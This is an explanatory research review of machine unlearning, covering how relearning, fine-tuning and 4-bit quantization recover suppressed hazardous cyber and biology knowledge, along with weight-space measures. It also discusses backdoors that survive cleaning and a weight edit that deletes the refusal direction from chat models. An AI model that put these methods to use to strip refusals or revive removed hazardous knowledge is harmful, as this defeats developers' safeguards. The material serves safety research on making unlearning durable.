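Suppose an activation's coordinate along a high-variance component is 10 in the original model, 2 in the suppressed model and 9 in the revived model. The recovery ratio is (2 − 9) / (2 − 10), or 0.875. If the coordinates along a low-variance component are 1, 0.6 and 0.65, the ratio is 0.125. Unlearning moved the activation by 8 units along the first component and 0.4 along the second, so the first accounts for 99.8% of their combined squared movement.

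A recovery ratio above 1 means relearning overshot the original position, and a negative ratio means it moved the activation further from that position. The ratio is less reliable for components that unlearning barely moved, because its denominator is small. In the example, a random shift of 0.2 would change the second component's ratio by 0.5 but the first's by only 0.025.

After gradient ascent, most of the change lay in the first few components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components. Recovery was much lower along the low-variance (minor) components. These results are averages over layers, so they don't show whether some layers recover better than others.

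Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. The pattern also held when they varied the size of the forget set and when they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. All these checks used Llama-3.1-8B and the cybersecurity questions.

### Why variance affects the speed of recovery

The difference in recovery has a simple explanation in a linear layer. Suppose unlearning has added an error e to the weight on component k of the layer's input, and the input has variance σₖ² along that component. Each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ησₖ², as in the two-weight example.

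After T steps, the error is (1 − ησₖ²)ᵀe, which is close to exp(−ησₖ²T)e when each step is small. The share that relearning has reversed is therefore roughly

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where c stands for the learning rate and any other constants.

If cT = 3, a component with variance 1 recovers 95% of its displacement, while a component with variance 0.01 recovers 3%. The second would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

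The activations as a whole can remain far from their original values even when the main components have mostly recovered. Xiao and colleagues also derive that unlearning displaces each component roughly in proportion to σₖ. For example, if one component has variance 1 and a hundred others each have variance 0.01, unlearning moves the first by 1 unit and each of the others by 0.1, for a total distance of 1.41. At cT = 3, the largest component has recovered by 95%, but the total distance is still 0.97, almost all of it in the minor components. The activations have therefore gone less than a third of the way back.

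### Where the formula may fail

How fast a component recovers depends on its gradient as well as its variance. In a fuller version of the argument, Xiao and colleagues approximate the curvature of the loss as the variance of a layer's input along one direction times the mean squared gradient along an output direction. A component with variance 0.01 could then recover as fast as one with variance 1 if its mean squared gradient were 100 times as large.

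The derivation also treats the network as linear in its weights near the original model, which is reasonable only if unlearning and relearning make small changes. Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning normally makes only small changes, because larger ones would ruin the model. But their gradient ascent model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 50%, which suggests that the changes were not small.

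Another assumption is that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. This is plausible when both contain statements about cybersecurity. It is less plausible when the relearning data are unrelated text, which restored much less accuracy than the same amount of forget data in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

The formula predicts how quickly relearning removes the displacement, assuming that relearning moves the model back towards its original state. If a different set of weights restores the answers equally well, the minor components may never return, however long training lasts.

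Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason why minor components might not recover even with long training. They argue that dominant components carry features common to many texts on a topic, while minor ones carry details of individual texts. Let ρₖ be the share of component k's variance that texts from the same context have in common. With B examples per training step, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is about √(Bρₖ / (1 − ρₖ)). For B = 16, the ratio is 12 when ρₖ = 0.9 but only 0.4 when ρₖ = 0.01. Relearning other facts would then provide little information about where the minor components used to be.

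The evidence that minor components hold such details is mixed. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) looked at which forget-set sentences most strongly activated the 400th component. In one model, these sentences included a technical result about a particular strain of rotavirus, but in another they included the textbook fact that a bacterium causes whooping cough. Measured by share of variance, the minor components in Llama-3.1-8B were less specific to the forget set than the top ten. The top ten components' share of the variance was 4.3 times as large on the forget set as on ordinary biology text, while for components 300 to 400 it was only 1.4 times as large.

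### Aiming unlearning at the minor components

If relearning rarely restores minor components, unlearning should last longer when it changes those components. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activation and the top principal components before calculating the unlearning loss, so only changes in the remaining components can lower the loss.

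They added MCU, which changes what the loss penalizes, to two techniques from Sondej and Yang. MLP Breaking trains the model so that its MLP outputs for forget-set texts no longer point in their original direction. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes common directions from the activations and gradients before using them to update the weights, which changes which updates are possible.

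The table gives accuracy before and after relearning. "Cyber" and "Bio" are the two WMDP subjects, and "Years" is a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. For the "similar start" row, Xiao and colleagues chose checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before relearning.

| Test and base method | Original model | Without MCU | With MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6% | 20.2 → 37.2% | 25.9 → 31.6% |
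| Cyber, the same, similar start | 57.6% | 23.6 → 38.9% | 23.9 → 32.6% |
| Bio, MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 22.8 → 26.4% |
| Years, MLP Breaking + CIR | 68.4% | 32.7 → 39.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |
| Cyber, MLP Breaking | 57.6% | 27.3 → 55.8% | 26.0 → 52.0% |
| Cyber, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 28.8 → 53.9% |
| Bio, MLP Breaking | 64.0% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 29.1 → 57.5% |

In the first row, MCU lowers accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. The gain in accuracy during relearning falls more, from 17.0 points to 5.7, but partly because MCU starts higher. The comparison with a similar start still favours MCU by 6.3 points. With about 41 questions, that is a difference of two to three questions, so the cybersecurity result alone would be weak evidence. MCU also does better on the other two datasets, and on all three with both Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which makes chance a less likely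 explanation.

MCU was much less effective without CIR. It lowered accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on the two WMDP subjects, and the models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. Aiming the loss at minor components is therefore not enough to make forgetting last. One possible reason is that the same weights affect many components, so an update meant for a minor component also changes dominant ones unless CIR filters it.

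Other results complicate the explanation based on variance. When Xiao and colleagues removed the top components but not the average activation, accuracy on the biology questions after relearning was 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU. The average is not a direction of variation, so the formula for σₖ² does not explain why removing it matters so much. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, also did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, with 28.5% accuracy after relearning. MCU did better on the other two datasets.

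*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite approach, suppressing the weak components of the unlearning gradient because updates along them are more likely to damage retained abilities. Its argument is about balancing forgetting and retention, not resistance to relearning. MCU did little such damage in the combined method, where accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 64.7%, compared with 65.0% without MCU.

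### Whether the unrecovered components matter

After ordinary gradient ascent, the unrecovered part of the minor components seems to make little difference to the tested behaviour. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 25.1% after unlearning and recovered to 57.0% after relearning. On the biology questions, it ended at 69.0%, above the original 64.0%, so relearning probably taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

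Here the dominant structure of the activations comes back, but smaller differences remain. CKA could easily miss those differences because it gives small directions so little weight. The differences may have little effect on behaviour simply because gradient ascent barely moved the minor components, so their small effect wouldn't show that the model can do without those components.

The MCU results suggest that larger changes to minor components do affect behaviour. Xiao and colleagues also tried relearning by training the suppressed model to reproduce the original model's activations on 80% of the facts. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions rose from 25.2% to 58.6% when the model had been suppressed with gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when it had been suppressed with MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU.

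Sondej and colleagues checked this separately by restricting unlearning to particular bands of components. Changes in the lower-variance bands generally suppressed answers more deeply, and relearning reversed less of that suppression. Their components come from the weight gradients rather than the activations, but the top 50 of each overlap by 65%.

Relearning acted on lower-variance directions as well as the dominant ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, among the leading components analysed, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the squared size of the relearning update and lower-variance components for the other 66%. A lack of weight changes therefore does not fully explain why the lower-variance components failed to recover.

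The unlearning method RepSelect weakens the top components of the gradient before updating the weights. On the biology questions, it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 16.0% to 2.0%, and relearning on other facts raised it to only 3.8%. The same relearning raised the original model from 16.0% to 16.8%, so further training alone does not explain the large remaining gap.

Sondej and colleagues then removed the top 512 gradient directions from the relearning updates, so training could change only the lower-variance components. They tried step sizes up to ten times larger, but the probability never rose above 2.7%, and the largest steps destroyed the model. If these components had failed to recover only because learning along them was slow, concentrating training on them should have helped. The result better fits the idea that the other facts contain too little information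 to reconstruct the missing ones.

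## How far unlearning moves the weights

Xiao and colleagues found that relearning leaves in place much of the change that unlearning makes to a model's minor activation components. Activations depend on the weights, so comparing the weights themselves is a more direct test. Researchers have mostly measured how far unlearning moves a model from its original weights, hoping to predict how easily the lost behaviour will return. They have much less often studied where the weights end up after it returns.

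### Forgotten photographs that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, a control that studies of large language models usually lack. They trained their main model, ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model retrained without ordinary aeroplanes still recognizes them, which leaves no forgetting to measure.

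The model retrained without the 500 photographs classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained every model for ten more passes through the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% for some of the unlearned models, while the retrained model stayed just under 50%.

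The retrained model learned almost nothing about the 500 forgotten photographs from the retained ones, so the models that recovered those answers must still have had information about the forgotten photographs in their weights. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the extra training used photographs the model had never seen, so the original training data seem to be especially good at restoring the old answers.

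### Distance as a predictor

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that these models relearn easily because unlearning barely moves their weights. They measured the weight-space distance, or straight-line distance, between the original model's weights and each unlearned model's. The methods whose models relearned most easily moved the weights least. One was SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original's. Fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, moved them further, and the resulting model resisted relearning better.

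This pattern comes from about a dozen methods that differ in many ways besides distance, so the researchers also tried increasing the distance deliberately. Their simplest method, Weight Distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, that noise moves the model about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66 units. After a single pass of repair, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was 43.5%, and relearning on the retain set raised it only to 61.1%. Weight decay took 100 passes to get similar results, with accuracy of 41.8% before relearning and 66.1% after.

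A second method, Weight Dist Reg, rewards the model for moving away from its original weights. It made forgetting much more durable when applied to a model already unlearned with SCRUB. This is better evidence that distance matters than the comparison between methods, because the starting model is the same. But the models most resistant to relearning were also the least accurate on new photographs, so some of their resistance may come from general damage rather than distance itself.

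### The straight line between two models

Distance says nothing about what lies between two models. Linear mode connectivity is a test of that. It follows the straight line between the two sets of weights,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ0 + tθs,

where t runs from 0 at the original model to 1 at the suppressed one. The models are linearly connected if the loss at every point is no higher than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

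L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ0) + tL(θs).

A rise above that level is called a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. They found none between the original and the model unlearned with SCRUB, but they did find one between the original and the weight-decay model, which resisted relearning better.

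Two models can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a ReLU unit with input and output weights of 1 and 1 is equivalent to one with weights of 10 and 0.1, but the unit halfway between them has weights of 5.5 and 0.55, and its output is about three times as large. A barrier between a revived model and the original would therefore rule out a close return in the weights but not a return to the same function.

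The size of the loss barrier was also a less reliable predictor of relearning than distance. Siddiqui and colleagues trained one model to have a high loss at the midpoint between its weights and the original model's. Its barrier was larger than those from the other methods, but it had moved only a short distance, and it relearned more than the models that had moved far.

Work on backdoors supports the same conclusion. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, and developers try to remove it with further training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports high error barriers along the path from backdoored models to their cleaned versions. The cleaned versions were still easy to corrupt again, and a version that had moved further along the same path was harder to corrupt. *Backdoor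 Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) finds that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often fails to move a model out of the region of weight space where the backdoor works. It recommends increasing the distance from the starting weights.

An unlearned model may not have to return all the way to its original weights to recover its original behaviour. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) evaluated language models at 16 evenly spaced points on the line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Behaviour stayed close to the original model's for much of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. Word-for-word recall faded before knowledge of the content did.

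Relearning may therefore only need to move the model back across the threshold. If forgetting starts at t = 0.7, a model that retraces a little over 30% of the line will give its old answers again while still nearly 70% of the distance from its original weights. Relearning may not follow this line, but the example illustrates how the outputs could return well before the weights do.

### Which weights moved

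A model's weights can also move far without the model forgetting anything in particular. Random noise moves the weights far and ruins the model, but a predictor based on distance would rate the result as very resistant to relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that resistance depends on whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

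On Llama-3.2-3B, NPO moved the weights by 1.5 units, while Selective Pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, moved them by 192. Chen and colleagues then retrained both models on a mixture of forget and retain data. They measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of a memorized answer a model can reproduce when given part of it. Extraction strength rose by 0.20 in the NPO model and by 0.26 in the pruned one, so the model whose weights had moved over a hundred times as far relearned slightly more.

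The pruned model probably also recovered without returning to its original weights, though this depends on how far relearning moved them. If relearning moved them by only a few units, as gradient-based unlearning does, they would still be nearly 190 units from the original.

Chen and colleagues call their predictor the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). For a weight Wᵢⱼ that receives its input from channel j, let fⱼ and rⱼ be the size of that channel's activations on the forget set and the retain set. The weight's importance to each set is roughly

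Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| fⱼ / rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ / fⱼ,

with a small constant in each denominator to avoid division by zero. If D is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The score is high if the changes are concentrated in weights important to the forget set and unimportant to the retain set. Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. The first receives activations of size 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second receives activations of size 1 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set. F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a score of 0.94, changing only the second gives −0.94, and changing both equally gives 0. Making any of these changes ten times larger multiplies the distance by ten but doesn't affect the score.

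The score is based on the fact that the gradient of a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation of its input channel. If a channel is inactive on the relearning data, training on those data cannot move its weights, so the changes made by unlearning remain, as in the networks of Stone and Jupp. This argument is weaker when the relearning data include forgotten text, which activates those channels again.

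Chen and colleagues therefore tested the score on models retrained with a mixture of both kinds of data, leaving out models that unlearning had ruined. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the rise in extraction strength. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always goes with less relearning. Because Chen and colleagues also designed a pruning method around the same idea as FRAG, they repeated the analysis without that method.

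| Models included | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| The 24 not made with their own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B only, without their own method | +0.13 | −0.71 |

When Chen and colleagues' own method was excluded, distance was nearly useless as a predictor, while FRAG remained a good one. The 24 models are not independent, since they come from a few methods applied to two base models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG is also poor at ranking gradient-based methods against one another. On average, it rated RMU above NPO on both base models, yet RMU's extraction strength rose about three times as much as NPO's.

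The results of Siddiqui and colleagues conflict less with these than they seem to, because their method added noise and then repaired the model on the retain set, so the models they compared still worked. Large random changes to the weights may help unlearning if later training restores the retained abilities and leaves the forgotten one damaged.

### Two students with the same outputs

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's outputs from its starting weights. It uses distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher was a language model with 100 million weights, trained only on English text. One student started as a model of the same design that had learned both English and Korean, and the other started with random weights.

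Lee and colleagues trained both students until their predictions on English and Korean text almost exactly matched the teacher's. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two models at every learning rate. The student that began with random weights learned at about the same pace as the teacher. The results were the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

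Both students had matched the same teacher, so their visible behaviour could not explain the difference in speed. The first student's weights must have kept something useful for Korean, even though training had removed nearly every sign of the language from its outputs. This is strong evidence that the capability survived, but it doesn't show that relearning returned the student to its bilingual weights. The student may have reached a nearby set of weights that worked as well.

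Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights survived. They took an unlearned model and replaced its weights with

(1 − α)θs + αβN,

where N is random noise of the size used to initialize a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation from the unlearned one.

Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to α, and even an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, meaningful gains began only at about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, so most of the effect seems to come from shrinking the old weights. In the best case, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the forgotten data, using 60–80% of the compute.

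### Whether later training heads back

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, address the question of return more directly by measuring the direction in which an unlearned model moves during further training. They used NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from the language model Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on unrelated tasks. They compared ordinary NPO with NPO plus their own addition, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which penalizes the model for being easy to change by fine-tuning.

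The table gives the cosines between the unlearning update u = θs − θ0, the later fine-tuning update v = θr − θs, and the update f that fine-tuning produces when it starts from the original model.

| Directions compared | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| u and f | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| u and v | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| f and v | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The cosine of −0.41 means fine-tuning the NPO model partly reversed the unlearning update. With ILU, fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning update, and more of the forgetting persisted. Wang and colleagues describe this as a turn away from the unlearning direction, though their formula covers only the fine-tuning step, not the combined change from θ0 to θr.

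A cosine of −0.41 is far too large to be chance in a model with 7 billion weights, but it is compatible with only a small return. The distance from the fine-tuned model to the original, as a share of the suppressed model's distance, is

√(1 + s² − 0.82s),

where s is the length of v divided by the length of u. This is smallest at s = 0.41, where it equals 0.91. However far fine-tuning moved the NPO model, then, it removed at most 9% of the distance to the original weights. If v was more than 0.82 times as long as u, the model ended up further from the original than before. With ILU, any movement at all in the measured direction increased the distance.

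These cosines come from a model that regained only part of its lost accuracy. The original model answered 64% of the questions on hazardous biology correctly, and NPO reduced that to 48%. Accuracy during later fine-tuning averaged 53% over six tasks. A model that recovered fully might have moved back more directly.

Fine-tuning also moved the original model, which had nothing to recover, in almost the opposite direction to unlearning (cosine −0.92). Some of the NPO model's apparent movement back may therefore be what those tasks do to any model, and anyone measuring it against θ0 would mistake ordinary training for a return. The third row also fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' explanation. They treat movement in the direction of f as a sign that unlearning is being reversed, yet ILU has the higher cosine in that row and resists fine-tuning better.

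None of these comparisons includes a direct measurement of the distance from a revived model to its original:

| Study | Models compared in weight space | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Original and suppressed | Distance and straight line |
| Chen and colleagues | Original and suppressed | Distance and FRAG |
| Cheng and Amiri | Original and suppressed; suppressed and retrained | Straight line |
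| *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* | Backdoored and cleaned | Path between them |
| *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* | Backdoored and fine-tuned | Separation |
| Wang and colleagues | Original, suppressed and fine-tuned again | Direction |

The relearned model can be no farther from the original than the distance unlearning moves the weights plus the distance relearning moves them. If each moves them by 1 unit, the relearned model is at most 2 units from the original. For unlearning methods whose suppressed knowledge is easiest to relearn, the relearned model probably stays close to the original in absolute terms, though it may be no closer than the suppressed model was.

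### Rounding the weights

An unlearned model can come much closer to a literal return without any training. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can also undo unlearning.

They illustrate the reason with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. With 4 bits, the allowed values are 25 apart, so everything from −12.5 to 12.5 becomes 0. Suppose a weight is 5 in the original model and unlearning raises it to 8. Both values round to 0, so the change is lost. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 1.56 apart, so 5 becomes 4.7 and 8 becomes 7.8, which preserves most of the change. Unlearning usually makes small changes because its learning rates are often tens of times lower than in ordinary training.

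Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that had learned and then unlearned a set of news articles. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of an article matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the retain set | 0.0 | 25.0 |
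| Gradient ascent, penalty on the retain set | 14.1 | 33.8 |
| NPO, training on the retain set | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO, penalty on the retain set | 16.6 | 34.1 |

After 4-bit rounding, three of the unlearned models scored within one point of the rounded original, which is the right comparison. The retrained model scored slightly lower after rounding, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the articles. Plain gradient ascent showed no recovery, but it had also destroyed the model's other abilities. Across the methods that protect those abilities, on both news and books, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

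Rounding reverses the weight changes less completely than the single-weight example suggests. Suppose unlearning raises each of 100 weights by 3, and the weights lie at random positions between rounding boundaries that are 25 apart. About 88 of them will round to the same value as before, but the other 12 will cross a boundary and jump by 25. Most weights are then identical in the original and unlearned models, but the Euclidean distance between the models has grown from 30 to about 87. The total change is still 300, since 12 × 25 = 100 × 3.

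Rounding therefore concentrated the update in a few weights instead of deleting it, so the one-weight example can't be the whole explanation. The suppression may have depended on many small, coordinated changes that a few large jumps don't reproduce.

The size of the update does matter, however. Zhang and colleagues repeated the unlearning with higher learning rates and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and training on the retain set, rounding had raised the word-for-word score on the books from 3.2 to 66.0. Under the new procedure, the score stayed at 0 after rounding. The larger updates sometimes seriously damaged other abilities. In one model, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

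Rounding the weights to lower precision did not restore what had been forgotten by Xu and colleagues' heavily damaged language models or Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten photographs stayed the same as precision fell, until the classifiers stopped working altogether at around 8 bits. The same classifiers had recovered almost completely after a few passes through the retain set, so relearning must do more than erase a small update.

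## Refusal that returns while the edit stays in the weights

Unlearning by training changes millions of weights at once, so it is hard to predict what undoing this would look like. A direct edit is easier to follow because the experimenter knows exactly what it removed. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. One of two kinds of fine-tuning restored much of the refusal, although the weights hardly moved towards their pre-edit values.

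### The edit and the fine-tuning

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that deleting one direction from this stream makes chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Researchers find the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

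Glass and colleagues built the deletion into the weights. If W₀ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

Wₛ = W₀ − a d(dᵀW₀).

The product dᵀW₀ contains one number for each input to the matrix, measuring how strongly that input pushes the stream along d. The edit removes this pattern, setting every number to zero when a = 1. Three Llama models received this full edit in all layers. For Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, the strength a varied from layer to layer, which weakened the direction without removing it everywhere.

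The researchers then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that 0.1% of these answers, or about 260, are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them, giving low scores for complying with harmful requests. The RLHF training data contained no refusals to copy.

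### How much refusal came back

Behavioural preservation is the share of the edit's effect on behaviour that remains after fine-tuning. If R₀, Rₛ and Rᵣ are the shares of 100 harmful requests that the original, edited and fine-tuned models refuse, then

P = (R₀ − Rᵣ) / (R₀ − Rₛ).

A preservation of 1 means the edit still has its full effect, and 0 means the model refuses as often as it did originally. SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of the requests at first, 4% after the edit and 62% after supervised fine-tuning. Its preservation is (0.60 − 0.62) / (0.60 − 0.04), or −0.04, which is negative because the model ended up refusing slightly more often than it did before the edit. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.10.

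The table gives refusal rates for all five models. The last column is a control, in which the original model received the same supervised fine-tuning without any edit.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | P, supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Original, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 99% |
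| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 79% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF undid 2%. Chance differences between training runs are probably small compared with this gap. When Glass and colleagues repeated the RLHF run on Qwen3-14B five times, the refusal rate stayed between 13% and 16%. They warn against attributing the gap to the training methods, since the data and settings also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high and more than twice as many steps.

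The control makes SOLAR's recovery look less complete. After supervised fine-tuning, the unedited SOLAR refused 79% of requests, while the edited one refused only 62%. Using the further-trained original as the reference gives SOLAR a preservation of 0.23 and raises the average from 0.31 to 0.36. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning still undid most of the edit's effect, about 64% on average.

The study doesn't include a model that never learned to refuse, so it is unclear how much refusal 260 examples could teach from scratch. Some of the refusal that returned may be newly learned.

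### How much of the edit was undone

The vector recovery ratio compares the length of the pattern along d in the same three models:

ρ = (‖dᵀWᵣ‖ − ‖dᵀWₛ‖) / (‖dᵀW₀‖ − ‖dᵀWₛ‖).

The ratio ρ applies to weights the kind of recovery ratio that Xiao and colleagues used for activations. A value of 0 means the pattern is as short as the edit left it, and 1 means it has regained its original length. Across 20 runs, including runs with a second edit described below, ρ averaged 0.4%. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, it averaged 1.0%, with a maximum of 1.86%.

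Because ρ compares only lengths, it counts any new pattern along d as recovery, even one that looks nothing like the old pattern. Glass and colleagues therefore also calculated a reversal fraction. Let E = Wₛ − W₀ be the edit and U = Wᵣ − Wₛ the fine-tuning update. The reversal fraction is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. It measures how much of the edit the update cancels. The average was 0.09%, and the highest value, 0.79%, came from SOLAR's refusal run with supervised fine-tuning.

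Suppose the original pattern is (10, 0), the edit sets it to (0, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0.01, 0.14). The new pattern has length 0.14, so ρ is 1.4%. But only 0.01 of the original 10 has returned, so the reversal fraction is 0.1%. The cosine between the new pattern and the removed one is 0.071, the same as the average Glass's team measured in the six refusal runs on Llama models.

The paper appears to contradict itself because it uses two measures of how much of the edit is undone. In the text, the reversal is at most 0.79%, but the first figure shows a model that refuses again after fine-tuning has undone 1.5% of the edit. The 0.79% is the highest reversal fraction. The 1.5% is above that maximum but within the range of the vector recovery ratio, ρ, so it is almost certainly the value of ρ for a single run.

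Glass and colleagues interpret the cosine of 0.071 to mean that about 93% of the update along d points away from the removed pattern. They seem to have subtracted 0.071 from 1, but the squared lengths of a vector's perpendicular parts are what add up. The square of 0.071 is 0.005, so about 99.5% of the squared length is at right angles to the removed pattern. The remaining 0.5% is still more than expected by chance. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, these patterns have 4,096 or 14,336 entries, and the cosine between two random ones would typically be about 0.016 or 0.008 in size. Fine-tuning moved the weights a tiny distance back towards the removed pattern.

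SOLAR returned to its original refusal rate without returning to its original weights. If fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit, the edited matrices are still at least 99.2% as far from their original values as they were before fine-tuning, and possibly further, since fine-tuning also moved them in unrelated directions.

### Brevity as a contrast

The second edit made answers shorter by strengthening a direction associated with brief answers, using the same formula with a plus sign. Glass and colleagues tested it on 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary, and the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF, with average preservation of 0.73 and 1.03 respectively. RLHF alone doesn't explain the short answers, because the unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training.

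They explain the difference between the two edits by proposing that fine-tuning undoes an edit to the extent that the training data oppose it. OpenOrca contains refusals, which oppose the first edit, but few examples that directly oppose brevity. The averages fit this explanation better than the individual models. After fine-tuning, the answers of all three Llama models stayed as short or got shorter, but SOLAR's went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and back to 128.2 after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B regained 9.7 of the 13.7 tokens it had lost. The paper doesn't report how supervised fine-tuning changes answer length in unedited models, so the data might have lengthened SOLAR's answers even without the edit. Varying the share of refusals in the training data would test the explanation more directly.

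The average ρ for the brevity edit after supervised fine-tuning was 0.04%, but this is not comparable with the 1.0% for refusal. Suppose the edit lengthens a pattern from 10 to 15, and fine-tuning adds 0.14 at right angles to the pattern. The length changes by less than 0.001, about 0.01% of the 5 added by the edit. The same addition to a pattern of length zero gave a ρ of 1.4%. The overall average of 0.4% mixes the two kinds of edit, so the 1.0% is the more useful figure for refusal.

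### Why a ratio near zero is weak evidence

Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the edit in place and restores refusal by other means. An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, likewise suggests that the model develops "alternate pathways". The low recovery ratio supports the claim that the edit stays in place, but it is much weaker evidence about how refusal returns.

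Fine-tuning hardly moved the weights in any direction. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, the update along d was 2.1% of the size of the original pattern, about 2.5 times as large as the update along a typical random direction. Even if all of that update had pointed toward the original weights, it would have restored only about 2% of the pattern, so the recovery ratio had to be close to zero regardless of what brought refusal back.

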